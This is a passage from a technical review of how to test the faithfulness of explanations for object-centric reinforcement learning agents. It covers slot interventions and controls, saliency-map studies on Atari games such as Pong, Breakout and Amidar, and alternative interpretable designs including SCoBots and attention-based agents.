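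The researcher can also edit the game, for example by moving the ball in the simulator, rendering the new screen and encoding it again. This measures how much the agent relies on the ball, regardless of which slots carry the information. It is the most natural test because the encoder receives an ordinary game image.

Delfosse and colleagues cite a case from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end. In ordinary levels, an attention map that highlighted the coin would have looked sensible.

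Removing an object is riskier than moving it because it can create a screen the agent never saw in training. Pong screens without an opponent never occur in training, although screens without a ball occur between points. The agents that collapsed when the opponent vanished may have been relying on its position, or its absence may have confused them in some other way. The readable decision tree was better evidence that they relied on the opponent's position. Moving the opponent's paddle to different heights while leaving the ball alone would test more directly which explanation is right.

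Interventions need more care when the agent has memory, as SOLD does, because it uses slots from many earlier steps. If the researcher changes only the current frame, the ball appears to jump, and slots from earlier frames still record its old path. They would have to edit the whole recent history so that the ball follows a plausible path to its new position.

Objects can also change slots after an edit. The encoder may put the moved ball in slot 4 instead of slot 2, and a slot-by-slot comparison would then show large changes in both. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* explains that in COMET, encoders trained on still images start each frame from the previous frame's slots to keep each object in the same slot. Starting the original and edited images from the same slots makes objects more likely to stay in their slots, but doesn't guarantee it.

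A swap can affect the agent's behaviour as well as the comparison. *SlotVLA* (2025) tested a slot-based robot policy with and without a mechanism that keeps slot identities stable over time. Without it, success on one set of tasks fell from 77% to 38%. A researcher whose image edit causes a swap could therefore mistake the swap's effect for evidence that the agent relies on the object. Encoding the unedited image several times with different random starting vectors shows how much the action varies when nothing in the game has changed.

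Researchers can find out which slots carry the ball's influence by combining this test with slot replacement, since moving the ball does not reveal this on its own. Suppose moving the ball changes the action probabilities by 0.40. The researcher then restores the original slots and copies in only the ball's slot from the edited image, which gives a change of 0.25. Copying in every slot except the ball's gives 0.20. In this example, a good part of the ball's influence reaches the policy through slots that a viewer would not associate with the ball. The two smaller changes need not add up to 0.40, because the policy can combine slots in nonlinear ways.

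| Intervention | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a slot | Whether the policy can act the same way without the slot | Unfamiliar input and shifted attention weights |
| Replace it with a slot from another frame | How the policy responds to different content | Unlikely combinations, wrong matches and leakage |
| Move or remove the object | How the whole agent responds to the object | Slots may trade places, and several may change |
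| Copy one slot from the edited image | How much of the object's influence goes through that slot | The slots in the two images must match |

### Lessons from saliency maps on Atari

Researchers have already tested saliency maps of convolutional agents this way. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 46 claims, 40 of which used a saliency map to explain the agent's behaviour. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

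Atrey and colleagues recommend writing a claim in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour follows. They tested three such claims using Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. Changing the state produces images that could appear in the game, unlike blurring a patch.

The first claim, a famous one, is about Breakout, where the ball breaks bricks at the top of the screen and good players dig a tunnel through them so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

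This is good evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it does not show that the maps were wrong. An agent that had learned to use a tunnel in only one place would produce maps like these.

The tests with the Amidar score display are harder to reconcile with faithful maps. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, changed it to random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. Across 50 samples, they compared changes in reward with changes in the display's saliency. The correlations were only 0.04 to 0.27, so the display's saliency was a poor predictor of which changes would lower the agent's reward.

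The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, since close enemies seemed brighter on the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and differed in sign among the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04. Measuring the correlation in the original frames was enough to show that the impression was mistaken, without any intervention. The same simple check would work for the claim that SOLD's attention favours objects relevant to its task.

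### Later replies

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) pointed out that Atrey and colleagues still relied on people to form the claims and inspect the results. Huber and colleagues automated the comparison for five saliency methods on four games, using 1,000 states from each game. One test replaced the agent's learned weights with random ones, a layer at a time from the output backwards, and checked whether the saliency map changed.

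When only the output layer was randomized, maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed less than maps from a simpler method that covers patches of the image. This is a relatively poor result, because the output layer determines the action scores. Slot masks from a frozen encoder would fail this test completely, since they don't depend on the output layer.

Huber and colleagues also separated what matters for the choice of action from what matters for the value of the situation, and the methods performed quite differently on the two. For example, moving the ball past the agent's paddle may greatly change the expected score without changing what the agent should do. A researcher testing slots should therefore compare the policy's attention with changes in the action, and the value network's attention with changes in the value.

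Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They summed saliency over each object's pixels, averaged it over 50 frames, and tracked it through training. In Breakout, agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks ruined the performance of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but barely harmed that of the others. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and score display had little effect on any of the agents.

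They also built a Pong game with two balls. In one version, only the first ball brought rewards, and in another both did. When trained agents could reach only one ball at a time, they most often went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents rewarded only for the first ball still gave the second some saliency and sometimes went after it.

So saliency maps can predict behaviour, at least after averaging over frames and agents. These results compare groups of agents and don't show that a map of a single frame explains the action in that frame. The method is still a good model for a slot study, because the researchers measured the maps, changed the objects and included a control change that should not matter.

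A successful intervention reveals only part of how an agent works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that explanation methods need test systems whose true workings are known. They rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can trace how each byte of a game affects the screen, and their versions reproduce 64 games exactly. Researchers can use this to test explanations of the game program, but the neural network that plays the game remains just as hard to understand.

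### Masking tests on other models

In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a driving policy. Their method finds recurring visual patterns, which they call concepts, and maps where the most important ones appear in the camera image. When they masked the highlighted regions in a sequence of 13 frames, the steering moved clearly away from its original course, especially in the early and middle frames. Masking the same number of randomly placed patches left the steering almost unchanged.

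The random patches are an important control because they show that covering an arbitrary part of the image does not have the same effect. But the 13 consecutive frames cover only one driving situation, and random patches may often land on empty sky or road. Patches over other cars or lane markings would be a tougher comparison. One sequence cannot establish Do and colleagues' conclusion that the highlighted regions are causally necessary for the decision.

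Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) used insertion and deletion curves on 500 randomly chosen photographs in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. For a deletion curve, they removed pixels from most to least important according to the map and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original answer. For an insertion curve, they started with noise and restored pixels in the same order. If the map is good, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, giving a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

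| Map | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Masks learned with the classifier | 57.46% | 16.01% |
| Map made by covering patches | 57.20% | 18.66% |

Overall, the learned masks did better at deletion and about equally well at insertion, although the patch-covering map was better at identifying the first 20% or so of the pixels. Formby and colleagues used noise with the same average brightness and spread as each photograph, and had trained the classifier on images masked with such noise. This comes much closer to meeting the validity condition than black patches would.

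The same method would work with slots. In the four-slot example, a deletion curve ordered by policy attention would start with the background, whose removal would barely change the action. A curve ordered by measured reliance would start with the ball. For insertion, the researcher could start with slots from unrelated frames and restore the original ones one at a time.

Curves like these also help when a policy can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Replacing both slots would reveal a reliance that replacing one would not, and restoring either one alone would show that it is enough for the policy. A researcher can test every combination of original and replaced slots, since five slots give only 32.

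### Controls for a slot study

The basic test compares the brightest slot with a randomly chosen one. If replacing the brightest slot changes the action no more than replacing the random one, the map does not show which slots matter to the action. The random slot should come from those that hold real objects, because an unfaithful map could easily pass a comparison with nearly empty slots.

To test how much of an attention map comes from the encoder and the plotting method, a researcher can connect a policy with random weights to the same encoder and plot its attention on the same frames. If those maps also highlight the ball and paddles, a similar map from the trained agent is weak evidence that the agent learned to attend to them.

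It also helps to include agents whose reliance on certain inputs is partly known, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels. For example, a Pong policy could be trained with the ball's slot always replaced by a ball slot from a random frame, which makes its content useless. A sound test should find that this agent relies on the slot much less than an ordinary agent does, and if it doesn't, the test is probably flawed.

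The study needs several seeds for the encoder and several for the policy, because two policies can reach the same score in different ways. Each image also needs to be run with several sets of random starting vectors. Testing thousands of frames from one trained agent gives precise results for that agent but little evidence about the design. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm in Breakout and compared 50 agents per version of their Pong game.

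The researcher should set a rule for choosing frames before looking at any maps, and the simplest rule is random sampling. Huber and colleagues chose their example pictures with an algorithm that picks varied game states, but found that it represented the game worse than random sampling when its settings allowed similar states. The sample should also contain enough frames in which objects touch or hide one another to report results for them separately. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the uncertainty should reflect the number of separate games, not the number of frames.

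Most of these tests take little compute. The researcher can store the slots and rerun only the policy, so trying ten replacements for each of five slots in 1,000 frames takes 50,000 runs of a small network per agent. Editing the game takes more work because it requires a simulator with movable objects and a new encoding of every edited image. Training enough agents would probably take the most compute, especially for a design as slow to train as STICA.

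## Other ways to give an agent objects or a visible focus

An agent's design can make some of these tests unnecessary by ruling out part of what they check for. Slot attention rules out little, because the masks are the same for every policy when the encoder is frozen, and a slot can hold information from outside its mask. Other designs find objects in a different way, take them from an existing vision system, or use no objects and let the agent choose where to look.

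We can compare these designs by where the objects come from, what a person can inspect, whether the picture depends on how the agent chooses its actions, what researchers have measured, and what drawbacks each design has.

### Other models that find objects without labels

MONet, a model from 2019, finds objects one at a time. At step k, a network outputs a number αₖ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which is the share that the new object claims of whatever the earlier objects left over. If sₖ is the share still unclaimed after step k, and s₀ = 1, the object's mask is

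mₖ = sₖ₋₁ αₖ, with sₖ = sₖ₋₁ (1 − αₖ).

If the first object gets 0.9 of a pixel and the second gets half of the rest, their mask values at that pixel are 0.9 and 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for later objects. The last object gets whatever remains. An autoencoder then compresses each masked region into a vector. IODINE instead processes all its objects at once, and it scored about as well as slot attention on CLEVR6. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, note that these early models were hard to scale up, a problem that slot attention addressed.

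MONet and IODINE show a viewer much the same thing as slot attention does. Their masks add up to 1 at every pixel, so Pong's score display is coloured in a plot of the masks whether or not the policy uses it.

SPACE, from 2020, uses a separate part of the model to describe the background, so it doesn't have to spread leftover pixels over its objects. It lays a grid over the image, and each cell can propose an object, with a box, a depth and an appearance vector, or nothing. But an object that gets no box ends up in the background, and a policy that takes only the boxes as input would miss it.

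Deep Latent Particles (2022) describes a scene with a set of points, called particles. Each particle has coordinates, a size, a depth, a transparency and a short appearance vector, and several can land on the same object. In 2024, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar built a robot agent that uses these particles. Its policy, the Entity Interaction Transformer, lets the particles attend to one another and to the particles of a goal image. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, report that the agent could handle more objects than it had seen in training. As with slots, the benefit came mostly in tasks that required reasoning about how objects relate and interact.

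Explicit coordinates make it easier than slots do to measure every position relative to the player. Derstroff and colleagues found that this helped agents a good deal when they had perfect object lists. It also protected them when the whole scene moved. In Alien, a maze game, randomly shifting the image cut a pixel agent's score from 1,644 to 277, while the transformer with relative coordinates went from 1,511 to 1,686, well within its normal variation. In Amidar, the pixel agent fell from 578 to 22, and the transformer barely changed (195 to 182), though it had scored much lower than the pixel agent before the shift.

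The other advantage is easier testing. A researcher can move the ball up five pixels by changing one number, instead of finding a suitable replacement slot in another frame. The appearance vector might still contain some information about the old position, though. Like slot masks, a picture of the boxes or particles shows what the encoder detected but not what the policy used.

### Objects from a segmentation network

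Instead of learning objects, an agent can use a network that already outlines them. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that such networks have largely achieved the goal of slot models. They compared three slot models with two segmentation networks, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), on MOVi-C and the more crowded MOVi-E.

| Model | MOVi-C, ARI | MOVi-C, overlap | MOVi-E, ARI | MOVi-E, overlap |
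|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The gap in overlap between HQES and the slot models is huge on crowded scenes, but HQES learned from about 151,000 images with labelled regions and the slot models had no such labels. Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to do without labels when good segmentation networks already exist. They are surely right for someone who only wants a working agent, at least where the network recognises the objects, but a network trained on photographs might not outline an eight-pixel Pong ball.

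Even with good object outlines, a system still has to identify which object matters. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that tends to rely on backgrounds. They cut out each object, greyed out everything else, and classified one of the cut-outs. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds in usual and unusual settings, accuracy for the hardest group of images was 83.6% with whole images. It rose to 96.0% when they used the correct answer to help pick the cut-out, which shows that the outlines were good, but the correct answer isn't available in practice. When they instead picked the cut-out by the certainty of predictions from a group of classifiers, accuracy was only 86.8%. On another dataset, this automatic method scored 88.6%, below the 91.9% for whole images.

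A policy has the same choice to make, and the Pong shortcut is a case of choosing badly.

Several agents already use segmentation networks. *Objects matter* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) introduced OC-STORM because an agent's world model can miss small or moving things that matter a great deal in a visually complex game. A person marks the key objects, a pre-trained network extracts their features, and a transformer world model predicts what happens next. Dyn-O, a mixed design mentioned in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, uses SAM's outlines to supervise slots. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2026) gives the policy a variable number of object tokens instead of a fixed set of slots, so that it copes better when a scene's appearance changes.

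OC-STORM's objects are easy to recognise because a person chose them, but a picture of them therefore reflects what that person thought mattered. OC-STORM also reads whole-image features, so the agent may be using something that nobody marked.

### Replies from slot researchers

Slot researchers have largely conceded that finding objects is a poor test of a representation. Singh and colleagues cite Rubinstein and colleagues on this point but keep the original goal of learning without labels. They test slots by connecting them to a language model that answers questions about photographs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best slot model scored 58.3% on one set of questions, compared with 61.8% for ordinary features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision network, and 40.3% for random noise. The slot models used 7 vectors per image instead of 196.

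They also propose a score that comes unusually close to the question about agents. It asks whether the model answered correctly and whether it used the right slots:

score = (1/N) Σ [answer correct] × overlap(masks of the top K slots, true region).

The sum runs over N questions, and K is the number of objects a question concerns. The top slots are those with the largest gradients, meaning a tiny change in them would affect the output most. A correct answer scores 0.6 if these slots overlap the right objects by 60%, and 0 if they cover none of them.

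Someone could compute a similar score for a Pong agent from the gradient of the chosen action. The score would measure whether the agent uses the objects a person thinks it should, so an agent that follows the opponent's paddle would score badly. It would not measure faithfulness, because gradients can also give a wrong estimate of how much a larger change would matter.

Kapl and colleagues make a different case for slots, which helped most in their tests when data, the variety of training objects or computing power was limited. They trained small transformers to answer questions about synthetic scenes, then tested them on objects that combined familiar properties in new ways, such as a known shape in a known material it hadn't been paired with before. In one set of scenes with a moderate variety of training objects, a two-layer transformer scored 71.1% with seven slots and 58.8% with 256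 ordinary feature vectors. With five layers, the difference was smaller, at 73.3% with slots and 70.3% with ordinary features. When the training objects were more varied, ordinary features scored higher, at 85.4% against 82.5% for slots.

*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, November 2026) reported a less favourable result. It also connected slots to large language models, but found that ordinary features did better on nearly every test. The gap was widest for locating an object from a description. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, DINOv2's features scored 69.5 and the best slot model scored 41.4. Larger language models made better use of the ordinary features but gained less from slots, and raising the number of slots to 64 or 144 did not close the gap.

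To find out what went wrong, Dey and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with a plain average of the DINOv2 features under the mask. For FT-DINOSAUR with seven slots, this raised the accuracy of predicting an object's category from 49.1% to 61.2%. The mask was therefore usable, but the slot's vector had lost information present in the features. The same replacement made no difference for a DINOSAUR model built on DINOv2 (62.8% both times), so their claim that this loss is inherent to slot encoding goes too far. FT-DINOSAUR also retrains its vision network, which might explain the loss.

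None of these studies involved agents. Most policies are small networks that learn from scratch with little feedback, which is closer to the conditions in which Kapl and colleagues found slots useful than to a large language model reading photographs. Even so, evaluations of slot-based agents should include the simple alternative of averaging good features under a good mask.

### Object masks and object channels

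A simpler approach keeps the convolutional agent and changes its image. In the 2025 study with the lazy Pong opponent, Blüml and colleagues blacked out everything outside the boxes around detected objects. They tried four versions:

- Object masks keep each object's original pixels.
- Binary masks fill every box with white.
- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes, or object channels, put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

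They found the objects with the same software as *OCAtari*. *OCAtari* (2023) explains that Atari games store information about moving objects in memory, so the program can read it there without a vision network. The table shows average Pong scores. Its pixel and property-list results with the lazy opponent are the ones described at the start.

| Input to the agent | Ordinary opponent | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
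|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Object channels | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The masked agents evidently did not depend on the opponent's paddle the way the others did. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent can avoid the Pong shortcut without symbolic rules. They think masks, together with a convolutional network's bias toward nearby cues, make the agent use the ball, the object that touches its paddle. This explanation is only a guess. The pixel agent has the same kind of network, and Pong's plain background leaves little to mask. Results also varied a lot, with only three seeds per design. The interval for binary masks against the lazy opponent ran from −2 to 20, so some of those agents may have learned the shortcut.

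Masking guarantees that whatever lies outside the boxes cannot affect the action, but it can also remove information the agent needs. In Riverraid, the player flies along a winding river, which the object masks removed. Agents with these masks still scored 7,939, about the same as pixel agents (7,849), apparently because they had learned the river's course from playing. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the pixel agents still scored 6,689, but the agents with object masks dropped to 2,904 because they could not see the change. Their flying depended on the river's original course, even though a person looking at their input would see no river.

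The masks also don't show which of the remaining objects the agent uses, since the software draws the same boxes for any policy.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) extended the work on channels in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* Agents with object channels did substantially better than pixel agents on altered Atari games they had not trained on, and they stayed competitive in the original games. They found that adding channels to the raw pixels also improved robustness and sped up learning. This combination is attractive for performance, but it makes the agent harder to inspect because the agent can once again use anything on the screen.

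In the 2025 experiments, agents with channels took about 6 to 10 hours per seed to train on an A100. Agents with pixels or single-image masks took about 2 to 4 hours, and agents that read a list of properties took less than 2.

### Decision rules that a person can read

SCoBots, short for successive concept bottlenecks, are the agents with readable decision trees that exposed the Pong shortcut. The trees work on relations between objects, so a simple rule for Pong might be:

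if (height of ball − height of own paddle) > 2, move up; if it is < −2, move down.

Here a person reads the policy itself, so no separate map has to match it, and anyone can work out what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else. When Delfosse and colleagues saw that the tree compared the paddles, they could remove the opponent's position from the agent's input and retrain it. So far, no picture of slots has led to a similar correction.

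The quality of the rule depends on what the list of objects includes. In Pac-Man, a list without the ghosts' colour leaves out whether they are dangerous, and in Skiing the agent needs to know which way the skier faces. Blüml and colleagues point out that the designers had to adapt the object extractors to such details for each game. A tree with hundreds of branches is also hard to follow, even though each branch is clear.

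Most of these agents received their objects from the game's memory. In 2024, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting published a version of SCoBots that starts from pixels and learns to find the objects without labels. This makes the comparison with slot-based agents fairer, but it also brings back some of the same problems. If the extractor swaps the ball and a paddle, a rule about the "height of ball" will use the paddle's height instead. This is at least easy to check when the extractor outputs coordinates, because a person can plot them on the screen and see whether they follow the ball.

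### Attention that follows the agent's own queries

Some agents have no object representations, but their attention shows where they look in the image. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes one such agent. A convolutional network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations, each with a key and a value. The agent's memory, a recurrent network, produces four queries. For each query, ordinary attention over the locations returns a weighted average of the values. The queries depend on the memory from the previous step, so they are set before the agent processes the current frame. Each key and value includes a code for its position, so a query can be used to find where something is, what is at a certain place, or a mixture of the two.

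This agent's softmax runs over locations, whereas slot attention's runs over slots. All four queries can therefore give almost no weight to a location such as the score display, which slot attention cannot do. The queries are also trained on reward, so two agents with different strategies can have different attention maps of the same frame.

Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 Atari games. Its median score was 407% of a human's, compared with 285% for a strong convolutional agent without attention. On seven games, they replaced the queries that depended on the agent's memory with fixed ones, and the median fell from 541% to 275%. Changing the queries over time evidently helped, except in Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern and the fixed queries did better.

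The maps suggest strategies the agent may be using. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention runs along the paths ahead of the player. In Space Invaders, it stays on spots beside the ship, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one. It is easy to read too much into such maps, but Mott and colleagues did more to check them than most designers of slot-based agents have done.

In one test, they pasted an extra fish into Seaquest, on a side where none had appeared at that point in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was only painted on the screen and could not die, so the agent turned back and fired again. Attention and action responded together to a new object, but this is a single example, and an agent without attention might have fired too.

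A second test set every weight below a tenth of the largest in its map to zero and rescaled the rest. On four games, the agent played about as well as before, so it didn't need the dark parts of the maps, though the test doesn't show that every bright part matters. Nobody has established that the dark parts are dispensable in a slot-based agent's policy attention.

They also compared the maps with blur-based saliency, and the two matched well in the examples shown. One query mainly affected the action, and another mainly affected the value.

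A bright location can still contain information from elsewhere. For example, a bright spot on the paddle might contain information about the ball. Before the recurrent layer of the vision network, each location's features cover a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. The recurrent layer then mixes each location with its neighbours at every step, so information can travel one cell per step and could cross the grid's width in about 20 steps.

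Attention inside a network doesn't automatically provide such a map. Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, put self-attention between the layers of a convolutional agent, and their simplest version beat the ordinary agent on five of ten Atari games. They made their pictures of the policy from gradients, not from the attention weights. They call these pictures a faithful visualisation of the policy but report no experiment that tests them.

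### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, object that maps like those of Mott and colleagues don't line up with the screen. In Space Invaders, for instance, one map falls above and to the left of the enemies and another below and to the left. Pham and Cangelosi attribute this to overlapping convolutional filters, which let one object affect several neighbouring features.

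Their Interpretable Feature Extractor first divides the screen into non-overlapping patches, so each feature vector zᵢ depends only on its own patch. A small network scores each patch, a softmax over patches turns the scores into weights αᵢ, and the rest of the agent receives the products αᵢ zᵢ. Ordinary overlapping layers, which help the agent learn, come after this weighting, so each weight applies to information from a single patch. The input stacks four frames, so a moving ball leaves a short trail in the map of weights.

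On 57 Atari games, the agent scored about as well as an ordinary one. The published table appears to swap the mean and median. If they are switched back, the agent's mean score was 944% of human performance and its median 157%, against 922% and 140% for the ordinary agent. On six games, it also slightly outscored the agent of Mott and colleagues.

The case for interpretability is much weaker. Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye and report clear, accurate masks in all 57 games "regardless of the scoring performance". If an agent that plays badly produces an equally sensible map, the map is poor evidence that an agent uses what is highlighted. They also ran agents trained on Krull in Hero, and vice versa, and the masks still picked out objects. They take this as a sign of reliability, but the agents had never learned what those objects do. The agents may have learned to highlight whatever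 stands out. However, runs in which the agent got stuck doing nothing produced blurred maps, so training does have some effect.

A dark patch can affect the output too, because the softmax gives every patch some weight. A feature value of 50 with a weight of 0.01 contributes as much as a value of 1 with a weight of 0.5. Cutting off the low weights, as Mott and colleagues did, would show whether this happens.

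### Agents that see only the patches they select

An agent can also throw away everything it doesn't select. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha cut each frame into 529 overlapping patches. Every patch has one vote to divide among all the patches, using ordinary attention:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), importance(j) = Σᵢ A(i, j).

The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes. A small recurrent network then chooses the action using only the coordinates of those patches and its memory.

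Let T(x) be the ranked list of selected positions in frame x, and h the agent's memory. Then

if T(x) = T(x′), π(a | x, h) = π(a | x′, h).

If the frame changes but the same patches are selected in the same order, the action probabilities cannot change. Identical slot masks don't guarantee this, because two frames with the same masks can have different slots. A slot also encodes colour and shape, and may contain traces of things outside its region.

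If an agent of this kind played Pong by following the opponent's paddle, its patches might cover the two paddles and never the ball, giving a viewer good reason to suspect the shortcut. A slot-based agent's masks would show the ball in its own colour whether or not the agent relied on the ball.

The guarantee has limits. An unselected patch still contributes to the ranking, so the ball could affect the action by moving another patch up or down, even when it isn't in a selected patch. The agent's memory also holds earlier selections, which can influence the current action. And because the agent must always select ten patches, some of them may be useless. Selection therefore shows only that the agent may be using a patch, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

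The design also has major limitations. The network that acts receives positions but no colours or shapes, so it can tell a ball from a paddle only by position and rank. Choosing the top ten patches is an all-or-nothing step that provides no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent by evolution, which tries many slightly different networks and keeps those that work. This is practical for a network with a few thousand weights but much harder for a large one. They tested the agent on two tasks, driving a car around a track and dodging fireballs in a version of Doom. It would fail an odd-one-out task, where slots help most, because it can't pass on what the selected patches look like.

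### The designs compared

| Design | Where objects or focus come from | What a person can inspect | Does the picture depend on the policy? | What researchers have measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | Learned from images, usually without labels | Masks, and often policy attention | Masks do not if the encoder is frozen; attention does | Large gains on tasks that compare objects; no published test of single slots in a trained agent | Encoder training, slow policies, mixed or split objects |
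| MONet and IODINE | Learned from images, one object at a time or by repeated refinement | Masks | Not if the encoder is frozen | Mostly how well masks match objects | Slow and hard to scale |
| SPACE | Learned from images | Boxes and a separate background | Not if the encoder is frozen | Object finding, including on Atari | Objects without a box are lost in the background |
| Deep Latent Particles with the Entity Interaction Transformer | Learned from images | Points with explicit coordinates | Points do not if the encoder is frozen; attention does | Robot tasks with more objects than in training | Several points per object, separate pretraining |
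| OC-STORM | A person marks objects and a trained network follows them | Chosen objects | No | Game performance | Manual marking; whole-image features bypass the objects |
| Object masks and channels | A detector or the game's memory | The agent's exact input | No | Robustness to altered Atari games | Needs a detector; can hide things that matter |
| SCoBots | The game's memory, or learned from pixels in the 2024 version | The decision rule | The rule is the policy | Exposed and corrected the Pong shortcut | Object properties chosen for each game |
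| Top-down queries | The agent's memory, trained by reward | Four attention maps | Yes | 57 Atari games, an added object, removal of low weights | Long training; neighbouring locations mix |
| Interpretable Feature Extractor | A mask trained by reward | One map, well aligned with the screen | Yes, though how closely is unclear | 57 Atari games; maps judged by eye | Dark patches can still count |
| Selected patches | Votes among patches, trained by evolution | The ten positions that the policy receives | Yes | Two simple games, including altered versions | No colours or shapes, and only small networks |
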